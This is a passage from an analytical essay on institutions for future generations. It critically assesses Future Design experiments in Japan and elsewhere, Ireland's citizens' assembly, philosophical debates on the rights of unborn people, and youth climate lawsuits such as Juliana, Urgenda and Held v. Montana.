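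The method did not work in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where Saijo reports that about 30% of groups chose the sustainable option whether or not someone spoke for the future. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2023), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, point out that only about 20% of the urban participants were "prosocial", meaning inclined to consider other people's gains as well as their own, compared with 60% of the Kochi students. But this doesn't fit the Kochi results very well, because a spokesperson for the future made the most difference there in groups with less prosocial members, and almost none where all three members were prosocial.

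The researchers then tried a method they call "future ahead and back". All three members first imagined that they were the next generation and discussed what they would ask the current one to choose. They then returned to the present and discussed their real choice. If the two answers differed, they voted anonymously to decide. The share choosing the sustainable option rose sharply, to over 80%, but the new method also added a second discussion and, for some groups, a secret ballot. To find out how much the imagining contributed, researchers would need a comparison group that discussed the choice twice and voted without imagining themselves as the next generation.

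### Are participants just following a cue?

Participants who agree to speak for people living in 2060 know what kind of answer is expected. They may favour long-term plans because the organisers have, in effect, asked them to.

A recent experiment in Taiwan is open to this objection. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 950 people, about half of whom were randomly assigned to imagine travelling to 2050 and write about what they found. These participants then read that they represented future generations and that today's emissions affect the future climate. They were at least 11 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose a carbon tax over no tax. The effect could come from the imagining, the role or the reminder about emissions, since the control group had none of them.

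The choice was also hypothetical, and everyone received the same shopping voucher. Three of the four tax schemes looked attractive even without the exercise. One offered a rebate of NT$80,000 per person and would raise electricity bills by NT$11,000 a year. But the effect was about as large for the fourth scheme, which had no rebate and was expected to shrink the economy, so the exercise did more than draw attention to a good deal.

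Kuo and colleagues also discuss a 2025 study, by some of the same researchers, in which imagining the future did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups. They suggest this was because nobody had told the participants to act as representatives of future generations. If so, the assigned role has much more effect than imagining the future.

Simpler methods may achieve much of the same effect. In two experiments with more than 2,200 participants, *When money is not enough* (2026) found that people were more likely to manage a shared resource sustainably when they knew that a later generation would live with the result. Saijo reports that in Nepal, 64% of participants chose the sustainable option in the standard game, and 85% did so when the organisers made participants' reasons public and kept them for later generations. Any council could do the same with the reasons for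 its decisions.

Saijo's theory can be used to answer the charge of cueing. If existing institutions suppress a concern for the future that people already have, an ordinary meeting is not neutral either, because it prompts them to think as current taxpayers and residents. Future Design would then be correcting one cue with another. Defenders can also point out that the Kochi students gave up real money. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) tested people who played the game alone, with no partners to impress. Taking the future view first still made them about 16% more likely to choose sustainably.

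This is a good reply if the aim is to get living people to give more weight to the future, since a cue has done this in experiments. But it gives no reason to treat the participants' plans as evidence of what people in 2060 will want. In the experimental game, everyone knows that later groups want more money, so the game tests whether people will act on a known interest. A real town also has to work out what its future residents will want.

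The game also leaves out the difficulty of coordinating individual choices, because each group makes a single joint decision. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, a preprint reporting a field experiment, argues that people who care about later generations may still fail them because they cannot coordinate with one another. Imagining 2060 would not solve that problem. An assembly might help if its discussions produced an agreement that everyone had to keep.

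### Yahaba

Yahaba's first sessions lasted six months. The groups speaking for the present tended to project current worries forward, such as a shortage of nursing homes. The groups speaking for 2060 were more inventive, and proposed turning Mount Nansho into a nature park dedicated to Kenji Miyazawa, a famous author who drew inspiration from the mountain. That proposal reflects what people in Yahaba love now. Future residents may prefer a forest with no theme, or may never have read Miyazawa. SOIF's *The promise of future design* describes imaginary future persons as proxies for people who cannot express their own preferences. As with the Welsh Commissioner, nobody from the future can correct these proxies.

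Young people may not be any better at speaking for the future. Saijo thinks that older participants are more creative at it, perhaps because they are picturing a world beyond their own lifetimes. The United Nations University makes a similar claim in an article on the method, and says that young participants asked about 2050 typically talked about technology such as flying cars. Saijo describes his ratings of the two age groups as subjective, so this evidence is only suggestive.

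Participants voted on specific proposals that fitted the town's existing goals; the town did not adopt the volunteers' visions unchanged. The same residents later discussed the water supply and proposed higher charges, which Yahaba introduced. Krznaric says charges rose by 6% to help pay for decaying infrastructure. The mayor declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town" in 2018 and, according to Krznaric, opened a Future Strategy Office in 2019, which has since become a department.

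People rarely ask to pay more for water, so this is the most impressive result in the Japanese record. However, these residents had volunteered and already had practice with the method, and the town had been training its staff as facilitators before it took up Future Design. A town with failing pipes may also have to raise its charges with or without Future Design.

To show that the method made the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign residents to Future Design or to an ordinary discussion of the same length, give both groups the same facts about the pipes, and compare the water charges they recommend. To find out whether councils act on the advice, they would need a larger study comparing towns that use the method with similar towns that don't. The closest evidence so far is a large survey in one Japanese municipality, cited by Kuo and colleagues, in which taking the perspective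 of future residents made people more willing to accept higher water rates. This makes the Yahaba story more plausible, although the survey measured people's willingness to accept higher rates, which is easier than actually paying them.

Saijo lists other users in Japan, including the cities of Matsumoto, Kyoto and Uji, the town of Kijo, and the prefectures of Kyoto and Okayama. Japan has more than 1,700 municipalities, so the method is still unusual even if the list is far from complete. In 2022 the Ministry of Finance formed a Future Design team, which introduces the method to schools, communities and local governments. Kyushu University planned to teach it to all its roughly 2,700 new students from autumn 2025. These efforts fall well short of the movement's ambition, which Krznaric described in 2019 as a Ministry of the Future in central government and a matching department in every local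 authority.

Swinkels, de Vette and Toom ran three Future Design pilots in the Netherlands on housing shortages and water management. *Future design in the public policy process* concludes that the method can help represent future generations' interests but needs adapting to each new setting.

### From recommendation to law

Krznaric's main example of an assembly that influenced policy is the one Ireland's parliament set up in 2016. Its 99 members considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2017, 64% of them voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee took up their report and recommended allowing it up to 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66% of voters backed removing the ban, and that December parliament passed a law that broadly followed the committee's recommendation.

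Campaigners had been fighting the ban for decades, so the assembly was only one cause of the change. It probably helped by showing nervous politicians that ordinary people, after hearing the evidence, would accept a more liberal law than many had expected. But the case provides little evidence about long-term thinking, because the law took effect within weeks and the women who wanted it could campaign and vote for it themselves.

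The same assembly also discussed climate change, which is a better test. 80% of the members voted that they would be willing to pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, and in 2020 parliament legislated for the carbon tax to rise every year until 2030. Ireland also had European climate targets to meet, so the assembly deserves only part of the credit. Any later parliament can cancel the remaining increases with an ordinary finance bill.

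## Rights of future generations and youth climate lawsuits

Krznaric's third design principle, described in his Resilience essay, is to embed the rights of future generations in law, and especially in constitutions, to protect them from the short-termism of whoever is in office. Promises to the future would then be harder to cancel than Ireland's carbon tax increases, because most constitutions are hard to amend and a government with a temporary majority couldn't override such rights with an ordinary bill.

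In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler (2021) counted 81 constitutions out of 196 that mention future generations. But these mentions are often in a preamble or a list of aims that nobody can enforce, which may help explain why countries with them scored no better than others on the 2018 Intergenerational Solidarity Index.

People who talk about the rights of future generations may be making any of three claims:

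- Unborn people hold rights, which somebody alive now can enforce for them.
- Young people alive today hold rights that later harm, such as a hotter climate, will violate within their lifetimes.
- The state has a duty to preserve a shared resource for people who come later, whether or not those people hold rights.

Krznaric tends to conflate the rights of future generations with those of young people alive today. In the article that Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted, he wrote that a win for a group of American plaintiffs in their teens and early twenties would finally grant rights to "the citizens of tomorrow". But a court could rule for those plaintiffs without deciding anything about the unborn, as most courts that have sided with young people have done.

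### Can people who don't exist yet have rights?

The philosopher Richard De George (1981) argued in *The Environment, Rights, and Future Generations* that future people do not exist now, so they cannot have anything now, including rights.

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), Joel Feinberg argued that a being can hold rights if it can have interests, meaning roughly that things can go well or badly for it. Nobody knows who will be alive in 2150, but those people will certainly have interests that people today can damage. However, Feinberg thought the unborn have no right to be born. If everyone now alive chose not to have children, they would violate nobody's rights, because no future generation would exist to hold any.

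Even if people only acquire rights once they exist, as De George could still insist, actions taken before they are born can violate those rights, which is most of what Krznaric's argument requires. Someone who hides a bomb in a nursery, timed to go off in ten years, violates the rights of the children it kills, even though none of them was alive when he hid it.

Derek Parfit's "non-identity problem", from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is harder to answer. Who is born depends on which people meet and when they conceive, and large policies change both. Suppose a government opens a coalfield in 2030, and thousands of people move to the new mining towns. Two of them meet and start a family, and their descendant Maya is born in 2150. Her summers are dangerously hot, but she is glad to be alive. If the government had left the coal in the ground, her ancestors would never have met, and different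 people would be living in a cooler 2150. The policy didn't make Maya worse off, because without it she wouldn't exist. The same is true of nearly everyone else alive in 2150, so the policy seems to have wronged nobody.

Parfit still objected to the policy. He thought that, if the same number of people will live either way, an outcome is worse when those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This gives the government a reason to leave the coal alone, but it doesn't give Maya a complaint of her own, as a right normally would.

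James Woodward (1986), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, replied that it is possible to violate someone's rights without leaving them worse off. An airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race wrongs him, even if the plane then crashes. Maya could have a right to a safe climate that the government violated, even though she owes her existence to the policy. Parfit had considered a similar appeal to rights and suggested that people like Maya might waive theirs because they are glad to be alive. That seems a weak answer, because a government can't assume that everyone in 2150 will waive their rights. Woodward's reply works well for basic protections such as drinkable water. It is less convincing for a right to inherit a world as rich as today's, because someone could inherit less and still have everything a right usually guarantees.

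Neither objection affects the other two claims much. A sixteen-year-old plaintiff already exists, so no new policy can change who she is. A duty to preserve a forest can exist without a particular victim, just as trustees can look after a fund for grandchildren who haven't been born.

### The Philippines, the Netherlands and Strasbourg

Of the cases Krznaric cites, *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993) best supports the claim that the unborn hold rights. The lawyer Antonio Oposa sued on behalf of 43 children, by Krznaric's count, to make the Philippine government cancel its timber licences. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court reinstated it, ruling that the children could sue "for themselves, for others of their generation and for the succeeding generations". The court relied on the people's constitutional right to a "balanced and healthful ecology" and on what it called intergenerational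 responsibility.

The ruling that Krznaric says Oposa "won" only allowed the case to go to trial. Dante Gatmaytan (2003), in *The Illusion of Intergenerational Equity*, calls it a Pyrrhic victory because nobody pursued the case after it went back to the lower court, and no judge in the case ever cancelled a licence. The children also had a claim of their own, so the Supreme Court could have let them sue without mentioning the unborn. The ruling did have a lasting effect on procedure. Under court rules from 2010, any Filipino citizen can bring an environmental case on behalf of "generations yet unborn".

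*Urgenda*, the Dutch case, supports only the claim about living people. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) relied on the two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that protect life and private and family life. The rights at issue were those of Dutch residents, according to ESCR-Net's *The State of the Netherlands v. Stichting Urgenda*. The appeal court had said in 2018 that it didn't need to consider future generations, because people already alive, especially the young, would suffer from climate change in their lifetimes.

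The judges ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, a figure they took from the range that scientists and international conferences had set for developed countries. Krznaric also says that the judges made the government meet "its own stated targets", but the government had abandoned its 30% target for a lower one.

Six young people from Portugal sued 33 countries under the same Convention, in a case Krznaric has also cited. The European Court of Human Rights refused to hear it in *Grand Chamber decision Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), because only Portugal had jurisdiction over the applicants and they hadn't tried the Portuguese courts first. The Oxford Human Rights Hub explains in *Extraterritorial Human Rights and Climate Change at the ECtHR* that the judges feared turning the Convention into a "global climate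 change treaty".

On the same day, the court ruled for an association of older Swiss women in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*. The judges observed, much as Krznaric does, that future generations will bear a growing burden and cannot take part in today's decisions. But they said that states' legal obligations under the Convention extend to people currently alive.

### Juliana v. United States

Krznaric thought *Juliana* might be a landmark case. The non-profit law firm Our Children's Trust filed it in 2015 for 21 young people. The plaintiffs also included "Future Generations", with the climate scientist James Hansen as their guardian. They argued that the federal government had promoted fossil fuels for over fifty years while knowing the danger, and had violated their constitutional right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life". They asked the court to order a plan to phase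 out fossil fuel emissions and draw down carbon dioxide.

The plaintiffs also relied on the public trust doctrine, under which a government holds certain resources, traditionally navigable waters and their shores, as a trustee for the public. They wanted judges to apply it to the atmosphere. This argument suits future generations because a trustee who uses up the property has failed the later beneficiaries, whoever they turn out to be. District Judge Ann Aiken allowed the argument to proceed.

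To have standing in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit accepted that some plaintiffs had been injured and found enough evidence of causation to go to trial. One plaintiff said that water scarcity had forced her from her home, and flooding had made another evacuate several times. These injuries were all to living people, and since one injured plaintiff is enough, the judges didn't need to decide whether the unborn could sue.

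The judges rejected the case by two votes to one because of the remedy it sought. The majority reasoned that any effective plan would involve decisions about everything from public transport to the pace of the switch to renewables, and that judges would have to supervise it for decades. They "reluctantly" told the plaintiffs to take their case to politicians and voters.

Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, compared the government to one that shuts down its defences as an asteroid approaches. She argued that the Constitution does not allow the nation's wilful destruction, and cited its promise to secure liberty for "our Posterity". She thought that even delaying the damage would be a worthwhile remedy. The majority answered that she had offered no way to measure how much climate change would be unconstitutional.

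The plaintiffs then dropped the plan and asked only for a declaration that the government was violating their rights. Aiken allowed this, but in 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered her to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025, so the case ended after almost ten years without a trial. In an October 2020 essay, Krznaric still called the firm's lawsuits a "turning point", without mentioning the Ninth Circuit's ruling that January.

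### Why the plaintiffs won in Montana

Our Children's Trust did better in Montana. Sixteen people aged 2 to 18 sued the state in 2020, won at trial in 2023 and won the appeal by six votes to one. The Montana Supreme Court ruled in *Held v. State of Montana* (2024) that the right to a "clean and healthful environment" includes a stable climate. It struck down a law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing projects.

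Unlike the federal constitution, Montana's gives every person this right. It also requires the state to maintain and improve the environment "for present and future generations". The delegates who wrote these clauses in 1972 wanted the strongest environmental protection in any state constitution, and voted 79 to 7 to add the individual right. The judges said that because everyone in Montana holds the right, violating it was a concrete injury, even though a million other people shared that injury.

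The plaintiffs originally wanted a court-supervised plan to cut emissions, as in *Juliana*, but the trial court dismissed that request early on as beyond its authority. That left a smaller request for judges to strike down a particular law, which is ordinary work for a court. The Montana Supreme Court's *Synopsis of the Case* (2024) notes that the ruling still did not decide whether any given project needs an emissions analysis.

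The ruling in *Held* is based on the rights of living people, and the state's duty to later generations supports it. The judges mentioned "future Montanans", but the plaintiffs had standing because of their own rights.

### The law at the end of 2026

The firm's latest federal case, *Lighthiser v. Trump*, has failed, as *Juliana* did. Its young plaintiffs challenged President Trump's executive orders promoting fossil fuels. Ambarian (2026) reported in *Federal appeals court denies request to revive youth climate lawsuit* that judges ruled against them in June, and Drew (2026), in *Federal Court Dismisses Youth Climate Lawsuit Challenging Trump Executive Orders*, reported another defeat in August.

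In Canada, a climate case brought by 15 young plaintiffs finally went to trial in Vancouver on 26 October 2026 (Root, 2026, *Long-Awaited Climate Change Case Finally Goes to Court in Canada*). One plaintiff, Sadie Vipond, had to flee her Calgary home as a young child during the 2013 floods (Drugmand, 2026, *A Landmark Youth Climate Trial Against the Canadian Government*). The Canadian courts had already rejected the plaintiffs' public trust argument, so the trial is about harm to living people.

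In July 2025, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave its opinion on climate change, after the UN General Assembly had asked about states' obligations, including towards future generations. It called the relevance of intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations, "undisputable". The court used intergenerational equity as a guide to interpreting other law, and said that equity in general cannot displace the law or go beyond its limits. *What the ICJ's historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* (2025) therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the court turned an ethical principle into a legal requirement. The obligations the court found, such as a "stringent" duty of care to prevent serious harm to the climate, come from treaties and custom. They support the claim that states have a duty to preserve the climate, but they don't let anyone sue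 on behalf of a person born in 2150. The opinion is also not binding, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* points out.

National courts disagree about whether future generations have rights. In *Neubauer* (2021), Germany's Constitutional Court said that people not yet born do not yet hold fundamental rights, although the state has a constitutional duty to protect the natural foundations of life for them. The court ruled for living complainants because a climate law that postponed most emissions cuts until after 2030 would drastically limit their freedom later.

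Colombia's Supreme Court took the opposite view in 2018, in a case brought by 25 young people over deforestation in the Amazon. It said that fundamental rights also protect the unborn, who deserve the same environmental conditions as people today. The Colombian and Philippine cases are therefore Krznaric's best precedents, though both had living plaintiffs with claims of their own. A clearer test would be a case in which only the unborn would be harmed, such as one over a nuclear waste store that will start leaking in 300 years.

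### What governments did after losing

Krznaric doubts that winning in court is enough. He asks why governments would protect the rights of future people when they so often fail people alive today, such as those fighting for indigenous rights or against police violence.

International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* describes how the Dutch government complied by closing a coal plant in 2019 instead of 2024, doubling green energy subsidies for 2020 to €4 billion, and capping the output of the remaining coal plants. The pandemic helped it meet the 25% target, but emissions then rose back above the limit. In 2022 the government lifted the coal cap because of the gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Germany's parliament raised its target for 2030 from 55% to 65% within months, but in 2024 it dropped the binding annual limits for each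 sector.

Other governments did much less in response to court rulings. Colombia's judges ordered an "intergenerational pact" for the Amazon within five months, but the government missed the deadline. In 2024, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that Switzerland was already doing enough and did not need to do more in response to the Strasbourg ruling.

Montana's legislature has passed new laws. One requires agencies to count large projects' greenhouse gas emissions, but those emissions "will not be regulated", according to Mountain Journal's *Held v. Montana plaintiffs sue state over bills passed in 2025*. Agencies must also exclude emissions from extracting and transporting the fuel. Thirteen of the original plaintiffs and three others sued the state in January 2026, according to Our Children's Trust's *Montana Youth Enforce Supreme Court Climate Victory*. The state is seeking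 to have part of the case dismissed and to move it to another county. The plaintiffs are again asking for a statewide plan to control emissions, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Held v. State*. That request may face the same objection that led to the dismissal of *Juliana*.

Krznaric's doubt about enforcement is justified, but the Dutch result shows that enforcement can work. The order's numerical target and deadline helped because anyone could check whether the government had obeyed it. Constitutional wording didn't protect the Montana plaintiffs from a hostile legislature, although it gave them grounds to sue again.

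### Do such rights hand politics to judges?

Eggert reports in *Montana Supreme Court sides with youth plaintiffs in landmark climate lawsuit* that Montana's governor and Republican lawmakers accused the justices of overstepping their authority. The charge is hard to sustain against *Held*, which only let agencies consider information that the legislature had told them to ignore. It is stronger against Krznaric's proposal, because almost every policy affects future people. Courts would find a general right as hard to judge without making policy as the Welsh Act's broad goals.

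The usual defence is that courts exist partly to protect people from majorities. Krznaric can add that the Ninth Circuit's advice to go to the voters is useless to people who can't vote or campaign. The legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that judges should intervene mainly where the political process shuts a group out. He wasn't writing about future generations, but the process shuts them out completely.

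However, the lawyers in such cases are also proxies. In *Arigo v. Swift* (2014), a Philippine case about an American warship grounded on a coral reef, Justice Marvic Leonen warned that suing for the unborn could bind them to the result of a case they had no part in. He wanted to abandon the practice, or at least restrict it to emergencies in which no one represented could have a conflicting interest. Few climate policies would pass that test, since people in 2100 may want both a cooler planet and the wealth that cheap energy helped to build.

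Constitutional rights written in the 2020s would also bind the voters of 2100. This is an odd way to give future people more say, and it is hard to reconcile with Thompson's aim of leaving later citizens free to decide for themselves. Such limits are easiest to justify when they protect things nobody can restore, such as a species or an ice sheet, because losing those also takes choices away from later voters.

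How much power moves to judges depends on what they are allowed to order. The Dutch judges let the government choose its methods but imposed a stricter target than elected politicians had chosen. It would be safer for legislators to set the target and let citizens, or an official like the Welsh Commissioner, go to court when the government misses it. This gives up some of the permanence Krznaric wants because a later parliament could repeal the target, though it would have to do so openly.
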